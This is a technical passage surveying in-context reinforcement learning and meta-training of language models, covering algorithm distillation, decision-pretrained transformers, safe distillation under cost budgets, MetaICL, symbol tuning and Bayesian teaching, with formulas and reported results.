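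The teacher for the grid worlds was A3C, which trains one shared network on the experience of many copies of an agent running in parallel. It used 100 copies. The teacher for Watermaze was a version of DQN, which learns the value of each action, and it used 16 copies. The training data contained 2,000 histories for each grid world and 4,000 for Watermaze.

With its weights frozen, the student improved from episode to episode in every environment. On the grid worlds, it reached the final performance of RL², which had trained on a billion steps of live interaction. On Watermaze, it came within 13% of RL². It was near-optimal on Key-to-Door, although few of the test tasks had appeared in its training data.

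The results depended on training data that recorded the teacher's learning. A comparison model had the same architecture and long context, but its data came only from teachers that had finished learning. Its returns stayed flat or fell in Dark Room and Watermaze. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its trajectories contain no searching, and a new task has to begin with a search. On Key-to-Door the model improved slightly, because the agent starts each episode at a random position, which is sometimes near the key.

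Laskin and colleagues also filled the context in advance with episodes from a teacher at some stage of its training. The expert-only model performed about as well as whichever policy had produced those episodes. The distilled student improved on that policy until it was nearly optimal, and got there sooner when the starting policy was better.

The context has to be long enough to contain some learning. Students began to improve when the context held about one episode, and learned near-optimally when it held two to four. The number of training tasks also mattered. On Key-to-Door, students trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks learned nothing on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best students had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

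These data take a lot of computation to produce, since every history is a complete run of reinforcement learning. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, also found that training was sensitive to its settings. On Dark Room with 1,000 histories, a random search had to try more than 400 combinations of settings to find a good student. Adding an attention layer built in advance to find repeated patterns in the history reduced this to just over 20. On Key-to-Door, the modified model came close to the optimum with up to 27 times less data than the original method. Neither version learned to generalise from ten goals.

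### What the ideal student copies

The loss is log loss again, so the calculation from the previous section applies. The best possible student outputs the true frequency of each teacher action given what the student can see. Let $w$ be the contents of its window and $u$ everything that determines the teacher's action probabilities $\phi(a\mid u)$. Then the ideal student is

$$\pi^*(a\mid w)=\sum_u p(u\mid w)\,\phi(a\mid u),\qquad p(u\mid w)=\frac{\sum_M\rho(M)\,p(u,w\mid M)}{\sum_M\rho(M)\,p(w\mid M)},$$

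where $\rho(M)$ is the share of training tasks that are of type $M$.

If the window contains everything the teacher uses, then $u$ is known, so the sum has one term and the ideal student is the teacher. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) derives this as a special case of a general framework. In this case, the distribution of training tasks does not affect the designed rule, but it still determines which histories come up often enough for the network to learn the right response.

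If the teacher uses information outside the student's window, the student has to average over it, so its predictions depend on $\rho$ again. Suppose a teacher tries two doors until one gives a reward, then always returns to that door, and the left door is the rewarded one in 90% of the training tasks. A student that sees the whole history returns to whichever door gave the reward, so the 90% is irrelevant. If its window covers only the current episode, the student starts each episode with no information about which door is rewarded, and apart from the brief search phase its best prediction is "left" with probability 0.9. On a task where the right door is rewarded, it will choose the wrong door nine times out of ten, however many episodes it plays.

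Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, write the ideal student as

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P_\phi(a\mid x,M),$$

with $x$ the full history, and conclude that algorithm distillation always amounts to inferring the task and then acting as the teacher would on it. The formula is correct, but they define the teacher as a function of $x$ alone. In that case $P_\phi(a\mid x,M)$ is the same for every $M$, the posterior weights add up to one, and the formula reduces to the teacher. Task inference only matters when something is missing from $x$.

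In the grid-world experiments, the student's window left out much of the information that determined the teacher's actions. A3C chooses actions using network weights, which depend on their random initialization and all the experience since then. The window held only a few episodes from one copy of the agent, while 99 other copies were training the same weights. A copy can therefore start heading for the goal before it has ever been there, because another copy found it. The window doesn't show why the copy changed direction, so the ideal student spreads its prediction over the goals that remain possible.

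This creates a mismatch between training and use. In the teacher's records, a drift toward one corner is evidence that the goal is there, because the teacher's weights already reflect the goal's location. After deployment, the actions in the context are the student's own, and a drift toward a corner may be due to chance. A perfect imitator would still treat it as evidence. The students in these experiments found their goals anyway, but the risk grows with the amount of information the teacher has that is missing from its record.

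### A bandit test with the odds reversed

The teacher in the bandit experiment of Laskin and colleagues had no such hidden state. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. In the version used by Ma and colleagues, it pulls each arm once and after that always picks the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_a+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_a}},\qquad \beta=1,$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far and $N_a$ the number of pulls. The second term favours arms with little data. An arm that has averaged 0.5 over 4 pulls scores 1.0 and beats one that has averaged 0.7 over 25 pulls, which scores 0.9. Both quantities follow from the list of past pulls and rewards. Given the whole list, the ideal student is UCB itself, whichever arms tended to pay in training.

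Laskin and colleagues tested this on bandit tasks with 10 arms and 100 pulls per task. The reward was concentrated under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time at test. On tasks from the training distribution, the distilled student, the expert-only model and RL² did better than chance, but only the student and RL² learned reliably. After the reversal, the student performed nearly as well as UCB, while the other two failed.

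The difference is largely due to the objectives. RL² maximises reward over the training tasks, where choosing odd arms tends to earn more, so its ideal rule has a built-in preference for them. UCB ignores arm numbers. The test is less demanding than it may sound, though, because if the odd arms were favoured 95% of the time, about one training task in twenty favoured the even ones. The student had therefore seen such histories, though rarely, and the experiment doesn't show what it would do with a kind it had never seen.

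### How a student can learn faster than its teacher

In all three navigation environments, the student learned new tasks from far less experience than its teacher had needed, although the teacher ended up slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the student's efficiency to the teacher's use of parallel copies. The teacher, A3C, pools experience from 100 copies, so the record of any one copy shows an agent becoming competent after a hundredth of the total experience, and a student trained on such records learns at that pace.

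They then produced the same effect on purpose. They ran A3C with one copy on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 in each history. The student trained on these shortened histories learned new tasks much faster than A3C did.

Deleting episodes changes what the student has to predict. In the full record of a slow learner, one episode hardly differs from the next, so a student that just repeats the policy in its context window incurs almost no extra loss. In the shortened record, the policy changes noticeably between neighbouring episodes, and the student has to predict that change. It also has to average over what might have happened in the nine deleted episodes. The teacher may have found the key in one of them, so after several episodes without a reward, the best prediction for the next is spread over the places where the key could still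 be.

That amounts to a way of searching, and it draws on the range of tasks in training. A3C had no such knowledge because it started from random weights on every task. Part of the student's speed may therefore come from the task prior, although the experiments do not separate this from the effect of shortening the record. When the record is complete and the teacher is an algorithm like UCB, the designed rule is a few lines of code that anyone can run for comparison. Shortening the record replaces that rule with an average over deleted episodes, which no one has written out explicitly, so the designer loses that comparison.

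### Labelling with the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do without a teacher that learns. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains on the right answers. For each training task $\tau$ they collect a dataset $D$ of interactions, which may come from random behaviour. They pick a query state $s$ separately and label it with the action $a^*$ that is optimal in that task. The transformer minimises

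$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log M_\theta\big(a^*\mid s,\,D_j\big)\Big],$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in $D$ and $M_\theta$ is the transformer's distribution over actions. Somebody has to know the optimal action during training. In a simulator that may be easy, and otherwise Lee and colleagues suggest running a reliable but slow algorithm on each training task to find it.

The label depends on the task, which the transformer can't see, so the ideal output is an average over tasks:

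$$M^*(a\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s),$$

with $\pi^*_\tau$ the optimal policy for task $\tau$. Sampling an action from this mixture is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and taking its best action. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) lays out the procedure in those steps: form a posterior over tasks from the data, sample a task, and follow its optimal policy. In bandits this is Thompson sampling, and the general method is posterior sampling. If the data make it 70% likely that arm A is best and 30% likely that arm B is, the model pulls A seven times in ten. It keeps trying B as long as B might be better, although nothing in the training asked it to explore. Lee and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to posterior sampling under some conditions.

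In the bandit experiment, each task had five arms with average payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The datasets contained up to 500 pulls, split among the arms in random proportions. When DPT had to pick the best arm from a fixed dataset, it matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat both the rule that picks the highest average and a rule that marks down arms with little data. When it had to gather its own data, it explored about as well as algorithms designed for exploration. After training on problems in which the arms' payoffs followed a shared linear formula, which DPT was not given, it matched an algorithm that is given the formula's features in advance, even when the datasets came from a learner that did not use this structure.

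DPT and algorithm distillation specify different kinds of rules. A DPT trained on the odd-and-even bandit would start out favouring the odd arms, because the rule it is designed to follow includes the task prior. This preference would change as evidence came in, whereas a student of UCB has no such initial preference to correct. DPT is also not limited by the skill of whoever collected its data, but a distilled student has no better behaviour to copy once its teacher stops improving.

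Posterior sampling never pulls an arm solely for information, as the eleven-armed bandit from the background section shows. The arm whose payout reveals the best arm is never itself the best, so it never appears as a label in DPT training, and the ideal DPT gives it probability zero. If the dataset already contained someone else's pull of that arm, the model could use the result, but it would never choose to pull that arm itself.

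### How much data imitation needs

Lin and colleagues describe both methods in one framework. A *context algorithm* acts in the environment and produces the history, and an *expert* supplies the action that the transformer should predict at each step. In algorithm distillation the two are the same. In DPT the expert is given the task and supplies the optimal action. In a third version the expert isn't given the task, but estimates the best action from the complete history, including the part after the current step. In every case the ideal transformer outputs the expert's average choice, given the history so far.

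In the first two cases, this average does not depend on the algorithm that gathered the data. For DPT, this follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a history under a given task is the product of the probabilities of the environment's responses and the context algorithm's choices. If those choices depend only on the visible history, their probabilities are the same under every task and cancel out of the posterior. The cancellation fails in the third version, where the label depends on what the context algorithm goes on to do, and for an A3C copy that reacts to discoveries outside its own record.

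Their error bound limits how far a trained transformer can fall short of this ideal. The bound grows with the capacity of the transformer, since a more flexible network needs more data to fit, and with a ratio that measures how differently the expert and the context algorithm behave. The ratio matters because the transformer trains on histories that the context algorithm produced, but in use it produces its own, which resemble the expert's. In algorithm distillation the two distributions are the same, so the ratio is as small as it can be. A DPT trained on random behaviour has to be accurate on histories it rarely saw in training.

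The bound assumes that some setting of the weights represents the ideal rule. To support this, Lin and colleagues construct transformers that closely approximate three standard algorithms. The first is LinUCB, a form of UCB for arms with a linear payoff formula. The transformer runs it by solving a ridge regression with a fast variant of gradient descent. The other two are Thompson sampling for the same problems and UCB-VI, which extends the optimism of UCB to small environments with several states. All three have guarantees that limit how much reward they lose while learning, and a good enough imitation has a version of the same guarantees. The analysis follows the classical theory of maximum likelihood, so it applies to a network that has minimised the training loss, but it does not establish that gradient descent will find that network.

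### A longer memory

The cost of attention grows with the square of the context length, so in practice the window is short and old episodes fall out of it. As the two doors showed, this changes the rule itself as well as the speed of learning. Ma and colleagues try to avoid the loss with recurrent algorithm distillation. Their model keeps the most recent steps in full. When that working memory fills up, a second transformer condenses it, together with the existing long-term memory, into a small fixed number of vectors $c$, and a learned gate $g$ blends these with the old memory $z$:

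$$z\leftarrow(1-g)\odot z+g\odot(c+\delta).$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and $\delta$ is a small learned adjustment. The policy predicts actions from $z$ and the recent steps. In training, the compressor first learns to summarise histories so that another network can reconstruct them. All the parts then train together on the teacher's actions.

One test of the memory used a bandit with an interruption. The agent makes 50 pulls, then spends some steps on random actions that earn nothing, then makes 50 more pulls on the same arms. The interruption does not affect UCB, since its averages do not change. The students were trained on 1,000 tasks with a 50-step interruption and then tested on 100 new tasks.

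With no interruption, every student reproduced UCB well. After 50 idle steps, a student with a 50-step window had lost all its earlier pulls and needed to start exploring again. A student with a 300-step window retained information about them, as did the recurrent student, which kept 50 recent steps and 15 memory vectors. At 100 and 200 idle steps, the recurrent student still matched UCB, while the student with the 300-step window got much worse.

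The long window could hold even the longest of these histories, so the information was available, but the model had trained only on histories of 150 steps. It learns a separate vector for each position in the context, and the vectors for later positions were probably never trained. The recurrent student reuses the same short window, so it never reaches new positions. The result is therefore a warning about running a student on longer histories than it trained on, and is weaker evidence on whether compression beats full attention.

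In the other environments, the recurrent student roughly matched or beat ordinary algorithm distillation while using only 19% as much computation per action in Dark Room, 42% in Key-to-Door and 7% in a set of robot-arm tasks. DPT did better than both on Key-to-Door, where the reinforcement learning teacher was poor and DPT had optimal labels. Ma and colleagues say the main weakness of their method is that training is unstable, because errors have to be traced back through many rounds of compression.

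More memory does not always help an agent, because old evidence can mislead it if its task changes midway. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that tests on new but unchanging tasks don't show how an agent handles such a change. The histories in all these experiments come from tasks with a fixed goal or fixed odds, so they contain no example of a teacher detecting that what it had learned was out of date.

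### Teachers that keep to a budget

A designer may also care about what happens during learning. In safe reinforcement learning, actions can incur a cost, such as for hitting an obstacle, and the expected cost of an episode should stay within a budget. Earlier work had distilled the histories of a standard safe learning algorithm, but the student performed poorly. Its return stayed below zero in every episode on two simulated running robots, and it rarely reached the goal in a driving task. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the teacher was the cause, because a safe learning algorithm that trains under one fixed budget never shows how to search for an unknown goal at low cost, or how to behave when little of the budget is left.

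So they wrote a teacher for the purpose. It first searches, more boldly when more budget remains. In their version of Dark Room, a 13 × 13 grid with 50 hidden obstacles, it tries a new move with probability

$$0.1+0.9\,\min(B/B_{\max},1),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ the largest budget in training, and it never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it finds the goal, it switches to an expert policy that takes the shortest route known to be free of cost. For the running robots, which have to discover a hidden speed limit, the switch comes with the first cost, and the expert then runs as fast as the budget permits.

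This teacher chooses its actions using only information that the student also receives. Kwon and colleagues checked this by rerunning the teacher on the logged observations, and for Dark Room it reproduced every history. By the earlier argument, an ideal student with the full record would copy the teacher exactly. But a Dark Room deployment has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps, and the student's window covers only 100 steps, little more than three full-length episodes. The teacher stores every obstacle it has hit since the start.

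Varying the budget in the training histories, rather than always using the maximum, raised the student's Dark Room return by 0.167 and lowered the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. In the two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, it nearly doubled returns but also raised the student's costs.

Kwon and colleagues also added a correction at test time, called A-Lag. A small extra output predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the model then acts according to

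$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, rises after an episode that went over budget, and falls after one that stayed under. The table compares this method on new tasks with Safe AD, which is plain distillation from the same teacher data. In the first three environments, the test tasks put goals and obstacles near the edges, whereas training mostly put them near the centre. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the running robots, the test tasks set new speed limits.

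| Environment | Episodes over budget, Safe AD | Episodes over budget, A-Lag | Final return, Safe AD | Final return, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 22.9% | 18.0% | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 20.7% | 16.4% | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 15.8% | 206.7 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 35.6% | 18.4% | 350.9 | 286.4 |

Neither method reliably keeps individual episodes within budget on new tasks. The formal requirement applies to the expected cost, so it allows occasional overruns, but overruns were common in most of these environments. The teacher, using its stronger expert, also went over budget in 5% of training episodes in DarkRoom and 7% in Ant. With a deliberately weaker expert, which supplied half the data, the rates were 5% and 13%. The students went over budget far more often in both environments, though they were tested on tasks that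 the teacher did not attempt.

A-Lag lowered the average cost in all five environments but usually lowered the return too. The multiplier explains little of the large improvement in Ant. With $\lambda$ held at zero, the same model went over budget in only 21.0% of episodes. Its policy trains on the same loss as Safe AD's, so the difference between them may be chance variation between training runs. When A-Lag did go over budget in Ant, it exceeded it by about 12 units on average, compared with 6 for Safe AD, so the average excess across all episodes was about the same.

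Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed context, raising $\lambda$ never raises the predicted cost of the next action. They state that this does not guarantee that the agent stays within the budget. The prediction covers only one step, it comes from a network trained only on the costs of the teacher's own actions, and choosing a different action changes the context, which the proof assumes is fixed.

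## Training language models to learn from their context

Before any meta-training, a pretrained language model responds to examples in its input by a rule that nobody chose. To change this rule, researchers usually fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of data selected for the purpose.

### MetaICL

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, fine-tuned a model on few-shot prompts. At each training step they picked one dataset and drew $k+1$ examples from it. The model read $k$ examples with their answers, followed by the input of the last example, and had to produce the missing answer. The loss was

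$$-\log P_\theta\big(y_{k+1}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x_{k+1}\big).$$

The training loss here includes only the error on the last answer, whereas the objective of Kirsch and colleagues sums the errors after every example. Training therefore doesn't penalize a model for learning slowly, as long as it has learned the task by the end of the prompt. At test time, the model reads $k$ examples from a new dataset in the same format and picks the candidate answer with the highest probability.

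Min and colleagues also trained a "channel" version, which predicts the input from the label. It reads $y_1,x_1,\dots,y_k,x_k,y_{k+1}$ and has to generate $x_{k+1}$. To classify a film review, it works out how probable the text of the review would be after the label "positive" and after the label "negative", and chooses the label that makes the text more probable. This is an application of Bayes' rule,

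$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y),$$

with the same prior probability $P(y)$ for every label.

The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 770 million parameters. The collection held 142 English datasets, covering text classification, question answering, paraphrase detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Min and colleagues split it into training and test tasks in seven ways, and 52 different datasets served as test tasks across these splits. Each prompt contained $k=16$ examples. The scores below are averages of accuracy or, for classification, of F1, a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

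| Training tasks → test tasks | Direct, no meta-training | Direct MetaICL | Channel, no meta-training | Channel MetaICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification → classification | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Other tasks → classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
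| Other tasks → question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Other tasks → language inference | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase detection | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

The channel version improved in every row. The direct version gained 6 points on classification after training on other classification tasks, but only 0.7 after training on other kinds of tasks. It got slightly worse in two rows. Variety in training helped it. It scored 45.6 on the small datasets after training on 13 varied datasets, but 38.8 after training on 13 that all involved sentiment, topics or hate speech. The model without this training scored 38.2.

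At the time, these were strong results for a small model. Channel MetaICL performed about as well as GPT-J, which had eight times as many parameters, and on the small datasets it beat a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the sixteen examples (49.1 against 46.4). Later researchers fine-tuned models hundreds of times larger on prompts of the same general form. They also asked what such a model learns from the examples in its prompt. There was already reason to ask, because including examples had barely improved scores in question answering. Direct MetaICL scored 46.0 with sixteen examples, while a model trained on the same question-answering datasets with no examples in its prompts scored 45.7.

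### The random-label test

MetaICL minimises log loss, so its ideal rule is the posterior predictive distribution over the training tasks. After $k$ examples, the posterior probability of a task $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau\mid D)\propto p(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(x_i\mid\tau)\,p(y_i\mid x_i,\tau).$$

Suppose that only one of the training datasets consists of film reviews. The factors $p(x_i\mid\tau)$ then identify the task from the reviews alone. Since that dataset always labels reviews in the same way, the ideal model can use the labelling it learned in training and ignore how the prompt pairs reviews with labels. The objective trains the model to identify the task, but it doesn't specify what the model should do when the pairing in the prompt contradicts the learned labelling.

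Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the pairing of inputs and labels in a prompt matters. They ran six language models, including GPT-3 and MetaICL, each in a direct and a channel form, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They replaced the label of every example in the prompts with one drawn at random from the possible labels. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. For the MetaICL models it fell by only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

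Making every label wrong hurt MetaICL's performance only a little more. It kept 92% of the benefit from examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. The direct version kept 95% of the benefit in classification even when Min and colleagues filled the prompt with unrelated sentences and gave them random labels. Such a prompt can still show which labels exist and what format the answer should take.

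Min and colleagues suggest that meta-training leads a model to rely more on the features of a prompt that are easiest to use, such as its format, and less on the pairing of inputs and labels, which is harder to use. The posterior above is consistent with this, because a model that can identify its training tasks without the pairing gains nothing from using it. This might also explain why direct MetaICL gained so little on classification after training on other kinds of task, since familiarity with a format and label words helps little when both change.

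Random labels had a much larger effect on some datasets than on average, lowering GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. Min and colleagues also acknowledge a reply by Kim and colleagues, who found that reversing the labels substantially lowers performance in classification. Since all the datasets had meaningful labels, a model could always use the ordinary meaning of a label such as "positive". The test shows that the models depended little on the pairing of inputs with labels in these tasks, but they might still be able to learn from it when nothing else in the prompt indicates the task.

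### Symbol tuning

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed the instructions from the training prompts and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the models had to infer the task from the examples. Positive reviews might be labeled "foo" and negative ones "bar", for instance. The symbols were chosen at random for each prompt from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and letter combinations.

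In the posterior, a task $\tau$ is now a dataset together with an assignment of symbols to classes. The reviews have the same probability under every assignment, so only the factor $p(y_i\mid x_i,\tau)$, and not $p(x_i\mid\tau)$, distinguishes the assignments. The ideal model therefore has to use the pairing of reviews with symbols, but it may not have to learn much from it. If it recognises a sentiment dataset, one example of each class is enough to show which symbol stands for which sentiment.

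Wei and colleagues tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 22 classification datasets. They tested the models on 11 others, with four examples per class and symbols that had not appeared in tuning. The table gives average accuracy before and after tuning. Random guessing scores 42.4.

| Parameters | Instructions and natural labels | Natural labels only | Instructions only | Neither |
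|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

All three models got better at using arbitrary labels. The smallest got worse at using natural ones, perhaps because tuning overrode some of its prior knowledge, as Wei and colleagues suggest. Even the largest model still scored far lower when it had to infer the task from arbitrarily labeled examples alone than when it had instructions and natural labels.

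The models were tuned only on classifying ordinary text, but they also got better at inferring list operations, such as removing the last element. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. Recognising one of the 22 datasets cannot explain these gains.

A final test reversed the usual labels in both the examples and the correct answers, so a positive review was labeled "negative". Before tuning, the models scored well below chance because they kept to the usual meanings. Tuning raised their scores by 26.5 to 34 points, but on average only to about the level of random guessing. A model that treated every label as an arbitrary symbol would do as well with reversed labels as with normal ones. The tuning prompts never reversed the meanings of familiar labels, so the objective did not determine how the model should weigh the examples against a word's usual meaning.

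### Bayesian teaching

Symbol tuning makes a model use its examples, but doesn't specify how much it should infer from them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues specified this by training language models to give the same answers as a teacher program that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and examines the resulting models. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user. Each flight $o$ is a list of four numbers for its departure time, duration, stops and price. The user has hidden weights $w$, one for each feature, chosen from $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$, and always prefers the flight with the highest $o\cdot w$, the sum of its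 features multiplied by their weights. After each recommendation, the assistant learns which flight the user wanted.

The Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for every possible $w$. After seeing the choice $c_i$ from the options $O_i$, it computes

$$P(w\mid D_i)\propto P(c_i\mid O_i,w)\,P(w\mid D_{i-1}),$$

where $D_i$ is the record of the first $i$ rounds. In the next round it recommends the flight with the highest expected utility,

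$$\mathrm{EU}(o)=\sum_w P(w\mid D_i)\,(o\cdot w).$$

One language model was trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. For comparison, a second model, the "oracle", was trained on the flights that users actually wanted. The oracle's labels are always right, but like those of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they depend on information the model cannot see, in this case each user's preference weights. Two users who have made identical choices so far may want different flights next, so the same context can come with different labels. The Bayesian assistant gives both users the same recommendation.

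With unlimited data, training on the oracle labels would also lead to a Bayesian rule, but a different one from the assistant's. By the log-loss argument, the ideal oracle-trained model gives each flight the probability that it is the user's favourite. Suppose that, with probability 0.6, the user values flight A at 1.0 and flight B at 0.9, and with probability 0.4 values A at −1.0 and B at 0.9. Flight A is more likely to be the favourite, but its expected utility is only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for B, so the Bayesian assistant recommends B. The assistant's labels also leave less noise to average out in a finite training run.

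Tsvilodub and colleagues measured "Bayes accuracy", the share of recommendations that match the assistant's. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored 84% after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle training, while the original model did little better than chance. The measure favours the model trained on the assistant's answers, since even an ideal oracle-trained model would sometimes disagree with the assistant. The two trained models also made different kinds of errors. When the Bayes-trained model chose wrongly, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. When the oracle-trained model chose wrongly, the figures were 48% and 26%. Reordering the earlier rounds had no significant effect on either model, as Bayesian updating requires when the evidence stays the same.

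Qiu and colleagues also tested their models outside the flight task and reported transfer to new recommendation and shopping domains, according to *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026). If the training did transfer, the models learned something more general than how to respond to flights, though the new domains may still pose the same underlying problem of inferring someone's preferences from their choices.

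### Whether choices follow from beliefs

A model can agree with a Bayesian assistant without computing anything like a posterior, so Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for one in the network's activations. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a quantity from the activations, to recover the assistant's probabilities for each of the user's weights. After four rounds, the probes' estimates from the middle layers were within a KL divergence of 0.25 of the assistant's probabilities in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the oracle-trained one. The probes recovered no such signal from the original model, although its input contained the same evidence.

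To test whether the models use these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the beliefs directly. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the assistant was confident about, for example, a user's dislike of high prices. They then blended this average into the activations of another conversation, across eight layers and 33 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the assistant's would change under the new belief, and stay the same otherwise. The Bayes-trained model did this in 77% of cases, with both kinds of case weighted equally, and the oracle-trained model in 52%, close to chance. Blending in a random vector of the same size hardly affected the recommendations.

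Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the assistant's expected-utility formula to the beliefs decoded from each model to calculate what it should recommend. For the Bayes-trained model, the results matched the assistant's choices in 86% of cases, only 2 points more than the model's own recommendations did. The researchers conclude that this model acts on its beliefs in a nearly Bayesian way and that its remaining errors come mostly from the beliefs. For the oracle-trained model, the results matched in 78% of cases, 9 points more than its own recommendations did, so its activations held information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

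The conclusion rests on two similar accuracies, but two procedures can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. The probability distributions give some further support, since those computed from the decoded beliefs diverged less from the choices of the Bayes-trained model (0.106) than from those of the oracle-trained model (0.354). However, the probes learned from the assistant's beliefs, so a probe may do part of the inference itself by combining evidence that the network stores separately. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no significant relation between how well they could decode the belief in a conversation and how closely the model's choice probabilities followed the assistant's.

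Bayesian teaching gave the model approximately the designed rule, but the model seems to compute it differently from the assistant, whose equation updates the belief one round at a time. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted attention so that evidence could pass only from each round to the next, Bayes accuracy fell from 84% to 56%. When they instead let the last step collect evidence from all rounds at once, it fell to 68%. The model probably does something closer to collecting all the evidence at once, although neither restriction reproduces its normal behaviour.

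### Teaching a model what to ask

The flight assistant does not control the evidence it receives. Li and colleagues used a Bayesian teacher to train a language model to also choose its questions, on three tasks. In the first, the model must work out three hidden logic circuits by asking for 18 of the 24 entries in their output tables. In the second, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others. In the third, it guesses a secret word from a list of 40 and receives feedback on each letter.

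The teacher holds a belief $q$ about the hidden state $z$, such as the user's tastes. After asking question $a_t$ and hearing answer $y_t$, it updates the belief to

$$q_t=\arg\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(y_t\mid z,a_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

The first term favours beliefs that make the answer probable, and the second keeps the new belief near the old one. If the family $\mathcal{Q}$ of allowed beliefs includes the exact posterior, this gives the same result as Bayes' rule. Otherwise it gives the closest approximation in the family, in the sense of KL divergence, and statisticians call such a method variational. For the next question, the teacher chooses the one with the highest expected information gain,

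$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H\big[p(y\mid a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\,H\big[p(y\mid z,a)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy. An entry in a circuit's table has a definite value, so the second term is zero, and the best question concerns the entry whose value is most uncertain. If the belief gives it a probability of 0.5, the answer supplies one bit of information, compared with 0.47 bits at a probability of 0.9. Unlike posterior sampling, this teacher will ask a question purely for information.

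The student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One version trained only on the teacher's actions, which were its questions and final decisions. A second version also had to write out the teacher's belief before each action, for example the estimated weights of the user's tastes and the resulting score of every film. Li and colleagues then varied one part of the teacher at a time. Each cell below gives the figure for the actions-only version first, then the figure for the version that also wrote out beliefs.

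| Teacher | Episodes with all circuits solved | Best film recommended | Attempts per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational belief, most informative questions | 92.0% / 92.7% | 8.5% / 34.5% | 19.2 / 3.4 |
| Variational belief, random questions | 50.0% / 59.0% | 10.5% / 17.6% | 15.2 / 3.1 |
| Exact or near-exact belief, most informative questions | 64.3% / 84.0% | 7.9% / 40.9% | 15.4 / 3.1 |

Before training, the model solved no circuits, found the best film 3.2% of the time and needed 32 attempts per word. The teacher in the first row solved every circuit, found the best film 41% of the time and needed 2.3 attempts per word.

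The teacher computes its belief from the visible record, so writing the belief out adds no information about the hidden state. The large gains on films and words must come from making the computation easier to learn. On films, the students trained on actions alone asked fairly useful questions but could not work out the recommendation from the answers. Li and colleagues recovered much of the teacher's success by applying an optimal calculation to the same answers. On circuits, the answers are entries in the tables, and the written belief made almost no difference to the first teacher's student.

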